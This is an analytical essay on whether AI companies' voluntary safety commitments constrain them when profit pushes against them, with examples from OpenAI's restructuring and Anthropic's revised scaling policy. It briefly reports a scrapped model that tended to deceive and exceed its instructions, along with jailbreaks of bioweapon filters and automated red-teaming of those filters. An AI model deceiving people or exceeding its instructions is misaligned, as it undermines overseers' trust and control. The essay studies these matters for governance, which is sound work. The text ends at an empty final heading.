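# Can Safety Commitments That Yield to Profit at the Margin Still Constrain Companies?

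## What it means for a commitment to yield to profit

Companies in many industries promise more restraint than the law requires. A manufacturer says it will cut its emissions by a certain year, or an AI company says it will not release a model until certain protections are in place. These commitments are voluntary, and the company usually writes the terms itself. Keeping them costs money, and the company often decides, month by month, whether to keep doing so. Can such a promise still change what the company does if the company will drop it once the cost gets too high?

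Suppose an AI company has promised not to release its next model without a filter meant to block requests for help making biological weapons. The model is ready in March, but the engineers want three more weeks, perhaps longer, to finish the filter. Each week of delay costs the company $20 million in revenue (assumed to be all profit, for simplicity), and a rival may launch soon. The company can wait, release now and add the filter later, or do something in between, such as selling only to a few customers it knows well.

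AI companies publish promises of this kind in frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out the safeguards their most capable models need before further development or release. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. A common threshold is the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of the frameworks as "if-then commitments", meaning that if tests find the ability, the company adds the protection. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve published policies by December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had capability thresholds,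 and a slightly different set of nine had conditions for halting a release.

### Promises that outrank profit and promises that do not

A precedence commitment is a promise that outranks profit, so no gain, however large, justifies breaking it. Economists call this kind of ranking lexical, because a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. The philosopher John Rawls ranked basic liberty above wealth in this way. *Rawls's Lexical Orderings Are Good Economics* (Cooter, 1989) summarizes his view that trading liberty for wealth would be unjust "no matter how small the sacrifice or how large the offsetting benefit". Under a precedence commitment, the company with the late filter would leave the $20 million a week out of its decision.

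OpenAI has a promise in roughly this form. In October 2025 it restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the terms on which the state did not object to the restructuring, the corporation's directors must consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director who wanted an early release could still argue that it serves that mission.

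A yielding commitment is a promise that gives way, by its terms or in practice, once the profit from breaking it is large enough. A company may promise to put safety ahead of profit, mean it, and still abandon the promise in the first month that keeping it is very expensive.

### When a promise holds

Two amounts decide when a yielding commitment gives way. Temptation is what the company gains in a given case by breaking its promise. Breach cost is what it loses by breaking it: fines, customers, staff, reputation. A company that looks only at money keeps its promise when

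temptation ≤ breach cost.

Suppose breaking the promise about the filter would cost the company $100 million. If the filter is three weeks late, the temptation is 3 × $20 million = $60 million, and the company waits. If the filter is eight weeks late, the temptation is $160 million, and the company releases the model without it. Now suppose a large customer has written the filter into its contract and would leave if the company broke the promise, which raises the breach cost to $200 million. The company then waits the full eight weeks, although the temptation is still $160 million.

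"At the margin" refers to the point at which releasing becomes cheaper than waiting. If breaching the commitment would cost a company $100 million and delay would cost it $20 million a week, that point comes at five weeks. The company will therefore accept a delay of up to five weeks, even though it loses money by waiting. How much the commitment constrains the company depends on how late safeguards usually are. It constrains the company nearly as much as a precedence commitment would if safeguards are typically two or three weeks late, but very little if they are typically six months late. If a rival's launch raised the weekly loss to $50 million, the company would wait only two weeks.

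This sum counts only the weeks still to come, so the company can end up accepting a delay in stages that it would have refused all at once. Say the company waits three weeks for the filter, and the engineers then ask for four more. The remaining temptation is $80 million, so the company waits again, for a total of seven weeks. If the engineers had asked for seven weeks at the start, the temptation would have been $140 million and the company would have refused.

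Breach cost is also an estimate, which managers make before anyone has caught the company breaking a promise. If they see a one-in-ten chance of ever paying a $500 million fine, the fine counts for about $50 million in their decision. If no court would enforce the promise, the breach cost is the future business, recruits and trust the company would lose. Economists call a promise self-enforcing when the company keeps it without a court because breaking it would forfeit more in future than it gains now. A breach that nobody can identify has almost no breach cost, and outsiders often cannot tell when an AI company has broken a commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether a company had kept them.

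### Four ways of yielding

The simplest way for a promise to yield is through a stated price. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), thought that every ordinary contract worked like this. The legal duty to keep a contract was, for him, only a forecast that whoever breaks it will have to pay damages. He cited an old English case about a man who had promised to grant a lease. The judge, Lord Coke, would not let another court force him to grant it, on the ground that the man had meant to choose between granting the lease and paying damages. Holmes also asked what difference there is, to somebody who cares only about consequences, between paying a fine and paying a tax. If the AI company owes its customers $15 million for every week it sells the model without the filter, it will pay and sell. At $25 million a week it will wait. (Holmes allowed for exceptions: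 sometimes a court orders a person to perform and jails the person who refuses, and then there is no price to pay.)

A company that uses an escape clause, by contrast, has not broken its promise, because the clause permits departure under stated conditions. Once those conditions are met, the breach cost falls to whatever embarrassment remains. For AI companies, the most important kind is the competitor clause, an escape clause (or sometimes a duty) that takes effect because of what rival companies do. Such clauses have a serious rationale, since one company's safety measures do less good if other companies do not adopt comparable protections, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out. But a rival's launch also increases the temptation to abandon a commitment, so a competitor clause tends to permit departure when the company most wants it. The clause's effect therefore depends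 heavily on who decides whether the condition has been met, and on what evidence.

Cost qualifiers such as "where feasible" are sometimes stronger than they sound. A central duty in British workplace safety law is that employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes the meaning of that phrase from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, in which the Court of Appeal held that it was narrower than "physically possible". It is not much narrower, because an employer must adopt a measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, as HSE explains in its advice on weighing the two. If delaying release to add the filter costs $160 million and the filter would prevent harm worth $100 million, a plain balancing of costs and benefits favours release.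 Under the British test the company would probably have to wait, since a cost 1.6 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The test also counts the benefit to other people's safety, which the company's own comparison of temptation with breach cost can leave out entirely. A policy that says "where feasible", and that the company alone interprets, does not require the company to apply this test or to count that benefit.

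The last way a commitment can yield is that the company rewrites it. All twelve policies in METR's survey provide for updates, which is reasonable because developers keep learning about the risks and how to test for them. But a company can use the same power when it has learned only that the safeguard is expensive. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, counts unilateral revision among the weaknesses of the AI laboratories' commitments. Contract lawyers call a promise illusory when the person making it keeps an unlimited right to decide later what to do, if anything. A published framework binds a company somewhat more than that, because the company has to revise it publicly, and staff, customers and journalists can object. Their objections then take the place of the breach cost in the rule. Other people can also hold part of the power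 to change a commitment. For example, OpenAI cannot end its memorandum with the California Attorney General unless both sides agree in writing.

### Wording and force

None of these ways of yielding fixes how strong a promise is, because a strictly worded promise can cost less to break than a loosely worded one. Suppose the AI company says it will *never* release a model without the filter, but nobody outside can check. Its managers put the chance of exposure at 2 per cent and the damage at $500 million, so the breach cost is $10 million and the promise lasts half a week. A competitor promises the filter only "where feasible", but a regulator inspects the company and rejects weak excuses. The competitor's managers see a 60 per cent chance that the regulator would impose the same $500 million loss, so the breach cost is $300 million and the promise lasts fifteen weeks.

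OpenAI seems to have promises of both sorts. OpenAI's older framework contains the stricter promises, while a narrower one from May 2026 carries the legal penalties, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the company's restructuring. OpenAI wrote the narrower framework to comply with European rules and with SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The memorandum with the Attorney General is a mixed case. It has the strongest wording of all and names a court in San Francisco for disputes, but it sets no fine. Its force depends on whether an Attorney General would go to that court and what a judge would order.

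### What counts as constraint

A commitment constrains a company if it has a counterfactual effect, meaning the company acts differently than it would have without the commitment. For AI companies, the difference can lie in what they release, when, to whom, and with which safeguards. A company can keep a promise that has no such effect. Suppose it promises to delay a model for eight weeks until a safety filter is ready. If it would have waited anyway, because a model that helps with weapons would frighten its customers, the promise changed nothing. A promise can also have a substantial effect even if the company breaks it, for example if it leads the company to wait five of the eight weeks and then sell only to customers it has vetted.

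Counts of kept promises are useful, but they don't show whether the promises changed what companies did. In an update to the first *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite a study of AI companies' earlier voluntary commitments. The companies did best on measures for tracing AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and worst on securing model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. That would fit the guess that companies keep the promises that cost them least, but they might have done the same without promising anything.

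Comparing a company before and after its pledge is a misleading way to measure the pledge's effect. One problem is self-selection: companies choose whether to pledge, and those already improving have the most reason to, since they need to change little to keep the promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* credits the leading AI laboratories with investing more in safety infrastructure than any law required. Their promises may have caused that investment, or the companies that wanted to invest may also have been the ones willing to promise. Laws can also change in the same years, in which case a before-and-after comparison wrongly attributes their effects to the pledge.

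A comparison group helps with both problems. Suppose that factories with a pledge cut their emissions from 100 units to 80 over five years, while similar factories without a pledge, facing the same new law and the same cheaper equipment, went from 100 to 86. The pledge would then account for about 6 of the 20 units. That estimate is too high if the pledging factories were already improving faster before they pledged, so a careful researcher also checks the earlier years, and confirms that the law applied to both groups.

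There is hardly any comparison group for AI companies' commitments. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that all the frontier companies adopted the Seoul commitments, and laws in California and the European Union increasingly require the frameworks that the companies first published voluntarily. Better evidence comes from cases inside the companies where someone changed an existing plan. Not For Private Gain reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no pushback. The planned date provides a baseline that outsiders usually lack, although the public does not know which models were delayed or for how long. Comparisons are easier for environmental pledges because there are many more companies to study, including many that never pledged.

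People who agree on these definitions still disagree about which promises are worth having. Some hold that only a precedence commitment changes conduct, because a company free to weigh safety against profit will choose profit whenever the stakes are high. Others hold that a commitment with a limit still binds below that limit, and that most decisions fall below it. Still others think the ranking matters much less than whether someone outside the company can detect a breach and penalize it.

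## The case that only commitments ranked above profit work

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped the central promise of its frontier safety framework, not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Many people had expected something like this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, wrote that AI companies promise to do something safe and expensive later, then "renege as soon as the bill comes due". The one exception he could recall was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for his company, DeepMind, and sold it to Google because Google agreed to an ethics board. Zvi Mowshowitz collected these reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and added his own view that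 Anthropic now had only statements of intent.

In its strongest form, this view holds that a promise that can yield to profit will yield whenever it matters, so only a precedence commitment changes what a company does. Few of the critics go quite that far. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, comes close when he writes that the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it "when the environment is not favourable". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them the way Ulysses's crew bound him to the mast, to stop him steering towards the Sirens. But Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He thinks the company should still answer for breaking a promise it benefited from. According to Mowshowitz, almost nobody wants Anthropic to pause purely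 because it promised to, if pausing would make no sense.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, takes a harder line in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, where he wrote in October 2026, "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". He thinks safety work at these companies sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship, and that shareholders and profit constrain their chief executives. He asks safety-minded staff to leave, rather than asking the companies for a better promise, and points to LawZero, a non-profit he founded, which has no shareholders.

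Four arguments support the strict view, and some are much better than others.

### Danger and profit peak together

Customers will often pay for the same abilities that make a model dangerous. A model that can find software flaws on its own is useful to a bank repairing its systems and to a gang breaking into them. So the model that crosses a capability threshold is likely to be the company's best so far, and each week of delay in releasing it costs more than it did for the previous model. Safeguards against stronger abilities probably also take longer to build.

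These two effects multiply. In the filter example, the company kept its promise because a breach would cost $100 million, more than the $60 million it would gain by skipping a three-week delay. Suppose the next model, the one people were worried about, would earn $60 million a week and its filter needs another ten weeks. Skipping the delay is now worth $600 million, and unless the breach cost has risen sixfold, the company breaks its promise and releases the model.

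*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, and the leading companies will have to earn a profit on that investment. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high".

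But some dangerous traits don't help sell a model. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in tests of whether it behaved as intended. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Most customers don't want those traits. Scrapping the release still hurt OpenAI (some users promised to switch to Anthropic), but the argument fits dangerous skill better than dangerous unreliability. The penalty for breaking a commitment may also rise with danger, since staff and governments care more about a frightening model. The argument works only if temptation grows faster than that penalty, and the trillions at stake show only that temptation is growing.

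### The company judges its own exceptions

If a promise can yield to profit, somebody has to decide when keeping it costs too much or when the risk is low enough to go ahead. At an AI company, that person is usually an employee who owns shares in the business, and only the company has the full test results. Those results often support more than one reading. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic has found it very unclear how much risk its models pose, especially in biology. Someone who stands to gain from the reassuring reading can sincerely come to believe it.

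Bengio says that for years he played down the arguments that his research might be dangerous, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He was a university professor at the time and had no product to release.

A competitor clause adds a second judgment, about what rivals are doing. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected the reactions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He was criticizing the race itself and did not propose ranking safety above profit. The AI critic Gary Marcus said that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions.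 Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to use its rivals' conduct similarly, as "a basically universal excuse" to proceed whenever holding back is costly.

A precedence commitment only partly solves this problem. The company no longer has to decide whether a delay is worth the money, but someone there must still decide whether the model is dangerous, and wishful thinking can bias that judgment instead. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means halting it for a year, everyone involved has a reason to find that it falls just short. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who read drafts of the new policy, thinks the old approach of strict thresholds did distort people's incentives and beliefs. This is a serious objection to strict promises whose triggers the company itself assesses.

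### One exception makes the next one easier

Much of the cost of breaking a commitment is lost trust, so a second breach costs a company less than the first. Suppose the first costs $100 million and the second costs $40 million, because people already expect less of the company. If delay costs $20 million a week, a company that would have waited up to five weeks before the first breach will now wait only two. Its managers can also cite the first breach as a precedent. A promise with no exceptions gives them no first precedent, and everyone can see when the company breaks it.

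Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, thinks he has watched this happen at Anthropic. He says employees assured him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI. In his account, Anthropic then abandoned that idea, its scaling policy became the new reassurance, and "that too has caved". Whether the company ever formally promised to stay behind the frontier is disputed. Marcus similarly accused OpenAI of eroding its promises little by little. Chris Painter of METR, the testing group, worries about a related "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company gives up fixed thresholds and danger then rises too slowly for any single moment to set off an alarm.

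This evidence is weak. Commercial pressure was growing the whole time, and it could explain why one company abandoned two assurances even if abandoning the first had no effect on the second. Companies can also yield on one matter and stand firm on another. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with standing up for its beliefs in a confrontation with the US Department of War, and has more hope for a stand that a company takes now than for one it promises to take later. He has also said that if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost, he will publicly admit he was wrong.

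### A price turns a duty into a fee

Holmes saw every contract as a choice between performing and paying damages. If people come to see a duty that way, they may take it less seriously than they did before money was mentioned.

The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock. Some parents came late, a teacher had to stay with their children, and the contract did not mention any consequence. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were ten minutes late or more. The other four changed nothing. After twelve weeks the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the count went on for another four weeks.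 The average numbers of late arrivals per centre per week were:

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and could not choose between them. The fine may have given parents reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst they faced. Before it, they did not know what would happen if they were late too often, which might have included the centre expelling their child. Or the fine may have changed how parents saw lateness. They had seen the teacher who stayed behind as a generous person whose patience they shouldn't abuse, and now they saw someone selling a service. That view could have outlasted the fine, which the researchers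 describe as "once a commodity, always a commodity".

Which explanation is right matters for companies. If the first is right, the small fine failed because it showed parents how mild the authorities were, and a large one would work. Gneezy and Rustichini agree that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Only the second explanation suggests that putting a price on a duty damages it. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, put the day-care situation to people in an online survey. Contrary to the original study, their initial results showed that respondents expected to be late less often with a fine, with no sign of the moral shift. Predictions about hypothetical lateness are weaker evidence than records of actual lateness, but the original result rests on only ten centres and one very small fine.

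Companies are also very different from parents. A parent may feel guilty about keeping a tired teacher late, but a finance department may have no guilt for a price to replace. The effect seems more likely among a company's staff. Engineers who would refuse to help break a promise might go along with a release once the company has budgeted for the penalty, though this is a guess.

A firmer version of the argument rests on how penalties are structured rather than on guilt. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal economist Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which people pay for doing something the law permits, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something it forbids. A price rises in step with the conduct, while a sanction jumps at the line between permitted and forbidden. Suppose the AI company owes $15 million for every week it sells its model without the filter. If its weekly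 profit rises from $14 million to $16 million, it starts selling. Suppose instead that it faces a single $300 million penalty for releasing without the filter. If the filter is three weeks late, weekly profit would have to pass $100 million before the company broke the rule, so small changes in the market or small errors in setting the penalty would no longer change its decision.

Cooter advised lawmakers to use prices where they can measure the harm, and sanctions where they know what conduct they want. Nobody can put a reliable figure on an AI catastrophe, which favours sanctions. But it is not clear that anyone knows the right conduct either. Thomas says that specifying sensible thresholds years in advance proved extremely hard. A sanction is also a finite loss, so a company that considers only money will accept it if it gains enough by breaking the rule. Cooter's distinction is a good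 reason for clear rules and heavy penalties, but it doesn't show that only commitments ranked above profit work.

### Precedence in OpenAI's corporate rules

OpenAI has twice tried to rank its mission above profit in its legal structure. In 2019 it created a for-profit company controlled by its original non-profit. The company's operating agreement included a warning to investors that the duty to the mission, and to the principles in OpenAI's charter, would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", and that the company might never make one. The agreement ranked the mission above an obligation to make a profit, so it protected directors who chose to forgo revenue, but it did not require them to hold back any particular model.

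It also didn't give them much power in a crisis. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The episode is an imperfect test of the precedence wording, because the board did not present the dismissal as a decision about model safety. But it did show that directors with the formal right to disregard profit still depended on staff who could leave.

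The terms of October 2025 are narrower and stricter. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, set out its conditions in a statement of no objection to the restructuring, alongside California's memorandum. The terms allow only the mission to count in safety decisions and expressly exclude "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The non-profit's safety committee can also halt a release, even one that falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

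Without those terms, the directors would have only the ordinary duty under Delaware law, which requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law does not set the weights, and courts accept almost any reasonable balance struck by informed directors with no personal stake in the decision. Only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce this duty. Directors deciding whether to wait eight weeks for the filter could therefore weigh $160 million of lost profit against the risk to the public and decide either way. Under the October terms, they have to leave the lost profit out of the decision.

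A director could still justify considering money by arguing that the mission requires OpenAI to stay at the frontier, which takes computing power and therefore revenue. The rule also applies only after someone classifies a decision as a safety issue.

There is little evidence that the rule has changed a decision. The safety committee twice asked for a delay and, by its chairman's account, met no pushback. That would be expected if the rule worked, but also if the managers agreed with the committee anyway. Jackson describes the decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra as seemingly unilateral and mentions only the test results as the reason. The company gave up revenue in the short term, but it could have done so as easily from fear of a costly public incident as from a duty to ignore stockholders.

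### Strict priority and the fixed floor

Taken literally, a precedence commitment has the absurd consequence that the company could never release anything. If any gain in safety outranks any amount of profit, the company must keep paying for improvements as long as they reduce the risk at all. Suppose the filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and another month of work would raise that to 99.1 per cent. The company has to wait, and a month later it has to wait again for some further improvement. Profit would matter only in choosing between two plans with exactly the same risk, which almost never happens. Without releases, the company would eventually run out of money for safety work too.

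Hardly anyone wants that. The sensible version of the view is a fixed floor, a minimum level of safety that profit cannot buy. The company then chooses the most profitable plan for which

risk ≤ limit.

If the floor is 99 per cent, a company whose filter blocks 97 per cent has to wait, whether the delay costs $20 million a week or $200 million. Once the filter reaches 99 per cent, the company may release the model and weigh further improvements against their cost. Bengio's remark that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable makes more sense as a demand for a very strict floor for one kind of harm than as a demand to eliminate every risk. British safety regulation already combines a fixed limit with the weighing of costs. Besides applying its test of gross disproportion, HSE treats some risks as intolerable whatever the benefit, and suggests a one in 1,000 chance of death per year as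 the limit for most workers.

A floor avoids the charge of absurdity and keeps most of what the four arguments support. It leaves open where the floor should be set, and one that the company cannot meet for years amounts to a ban on its best products. Anthropic faced roughly this problem. Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new policy, did not think the company should slow down merely because it could not prevent the theft of its model weights, even if the model could dramatically speed up AI research.

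A company can still remove a floor that it has written into its own policy. Anthropic's old promise was worded as a floor, and the company removed it with its board's approval. OpenAI cannot remove the October 2025 rule on its own, because California would have to agree.

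## The case that commitments with limits still bind

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, doesn't think the company gave up much when it dropped its promise to halt. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that a safety policy should get the most risk reduction it can per unit of "business pain". He thinks a company that gave business needs almost no weight would stop being competitive, and its rivals would not copy its practices. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he says a lone, voluntary pause was never a main goal. He wanted targets that would push companies to build safeguards, and practices that legislators could later require of everyone.

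Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic still promises unconditionally to keep its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with dates, and a Risk Report every three to six months. More demanding measures, such as securing model weights against foreign governments, became recommendations for the whole industry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, write that their first reaction to these changes was "rather negative", but that they became more positive after studying the Roadmap and the reports.

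Karnofsky's evidence is an insider's account, and outsiders can check little of it. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for this change the next month. One commenter on his post objected that he also stands to become very rich, through his wife, when the company goes public.

### The small decisions

AI companies make many decisions that affect safety, though arguments about safety commitments usually concern one huge decision, whether to halt a dangerous model. Smaller decisions include whether to exempt a customer from the filters, whether engineers can loosen a filter that keeps blocking harmless questions, and whether partners who sell the model on their own platforms have to run the same filters. In 2025 Anthropic published a report explaining why it thought its protections were adequate. Since then, Karnofsky says, staff have often objected to proposed changes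 because the company would have to explain them in the report's next update.

Suppose a customer worth $2 million a year asks for an exemption from a safety commitment, and publicly admitting the exemption would cost the company $5 million in lost trust. The company refuses. It might still break the commitment to avoid a delay costing $160 million, but by then it will have kept the commitment in many smaller disputes.

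How much a limited commitment matters depends on how danger is spread across a company's decisions. Suppose a company makes 100 safety decisions a year and its commitment holds in 95 of them. If every decision carries the same risk, the commitment covers 95 per cent of the danger. If the other five carry four-fifths of the danger, it covers only 20 per cent. Karnofsky thinks risk can be reduced in small steps, and he rejects the idea that disaster is almost certain without dramatically better safeguards. Someone who accepts that idea will see little value in the 95 small decisions. For the worst catastrophes, the lower figure is probably closer, because the most dangerous models tend to be the most profitable. The commitment still changes what the company does, contrary to the strict view.

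### What public targets get done

Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. He believes the company would not have achieved its present level of protection against biological and chemical misuse without a policy very much like the old one. Researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers, largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

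Besides building the filters, the company needed other teams to put them into the product, keep their running costs low and deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. These teams had different managers and priorities. A public goal, backed by the company's leaders, let the official in charge of the policy insist on their help. Without that goal, Karnofsky thinks, some teams would have made the filters a priority and others would not, leaving gaps. He isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

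Oliver Habryka of LessWrong doubts that the filters achieve much, and estimated that anyone serious could get past them in about ten hours. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that the demonstration Habryka cited involved a chemical weapon, which the filters did not cover at the time. The testers behind the demonstration agreed, and added that they later found a method that worked for biology after roughly 40 hours of work. They reported the flaw, and it has since been fixed. So the filters probably help modestly, by stopping casual misuse and slowing down a determined group.

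The effect on security was more mixed. The old policy led Anthropic to work harder to prevent the theft of model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. But a public target can draw effort away from work the company hasn't promised to do, and Karnofsky worries that Anthropic neglected many more mundane weaknesses as a result.

The next level of safeguards, which people generally took to require protection against state-backed hackers, created little urgency. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach it within about two years without slowing development drastically. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and compares this to a runner going faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record.

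The Roadmap offers a partial test of that theory. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its goals, which by 19 October 2026 included these results:

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Start long-shot security projects | Started by 2 April |
| Finish the first phase of those projects | Due 15 May, postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Report on how data retention affects safeguards | Finished 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
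| Publish a plan for policymakers | Met by 8 July |
| Build a better system for attacking its own safeguards | Finished early |
| Keep Claude's training in line with its published principles | Partly met, then retired |

The attack system is the most impressive item. Anthropic compared it with outside experts who had competed for rewards by trying to get past the company's biological weapons filters. The automated system did at least as well as the best human entry in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters. It needed one or two days, whereas the competitions had taken weeks or months. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of old targets, dates completion to 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule.

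But Anthropic chose these goals and graded its own results. It postponed the security deadline with ten days left, saying it wanted to put the staff on another security goal. It also decided against a new goal on data retention, explaining that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. This suggests that some of this work would have happened without a public target. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the new policy in detail and saw nothing in the Roadmap that seemed likely to bind the company in an important way. The jailbreak filters are better evidence that a commitment changed what the company did, because Karnofsky can explain how the work would otherwise have slipped, although he is also defending policies he helped to invent.

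### The incentive not to find danger

Thomas complains that strict thresholds distort people's incentives. Suppose, for example, that tests leave doubt about whether a new model could help a novice build a biological weapon. If the company concludes that it could, its policy requires a year's halt, which at $20 million a week would cost $1.04 billion. If it concludes otherwise, it can release the model immediately, with no filter. The company would then have a one-in-ten chance of being proved wrong later and losing $500 million. That is an expected loss of only $50 million, so its managers decide that the model has not crossed the threshold.

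If the policy instead requires only a two-week delay to add a filter, at a cost of $40 million, admitting the danger costs the company less than denying it. The company therefore admits the danger and builds the filter. The milder duty produces two weeks of safety work, compared with none under the stricter one.

Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure at Anthropic to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the old policy would then have required a pause or a slowdown. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. But on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed even a lower threshold, the ability to automate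 a junior AI researcher's work. It also acknowledged that the assessments were more subjective than it would have liked.

Two other decisions fit the argument. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stronger biological weapons protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It had no proof that the risk was high, but it had protections it could use. It had also just made the security standard easier to meet by excluding theft by sophisticated insiders. In November 2026, in a share-sale filing, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. Under the old policy, a very similar threshold would have required safeguards that Karnofsky thought impossible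 without something close to a pause. Under the new policy, the company could declare it with much milder consequences.

The timing is suggestive, but the models had improved a lot by November, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose important facts. The day before the filing, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain.

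A commenter called aysja drew the opposite lesson from Karnofsky's account, arguing that if the threat of a pause tempted Anthropic to understate danger, that casts doubt on the company's ability to govern itself, and removing the pause leaves it free to release very unsafe models. Karnofsky replied that people often feel pressure not to admit mistakes, and that this doesn't prove a failure of governance. His reply is fair, but aysja is right about the remedy, because an honest warning protects nobody if the company doesn't act on it. In the example, the milder policy helped because it still required a filter.

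Another solution is to let somebody else judge the tests. If an independent examiner raised the chance of exposure to nine in ten, denying the danger would cost the company $450 million on average, and it would accept a delay of up to 22 weeks. Anthropic's new policy requires outside review of its Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances. Otherwise, as Williams and Freund point out, the company will be judging its own work.

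### Promises that a company can keep

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and actually paused, though it believed it would then have lost its place at the frontier and its ability to do safety research there. It could have kept the promise and used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the risk from other companies. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and offered something else. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow.

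This is a good argument against relying on an implausible promise, but a weaker one for calling the promise useless. Williams and Freund never thought a pause likely, but they still worry that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. With the promise in place, such a release would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation. A company that would never have halted for a year might still have waited a few more weeks to avoid the embarrassment.

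They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much. It could have guaranteed a minimum level of staff or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. These commitments would be easier to believe than a promise to halt for a year and easier to check than a promise to be careful.

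### Pausing alone

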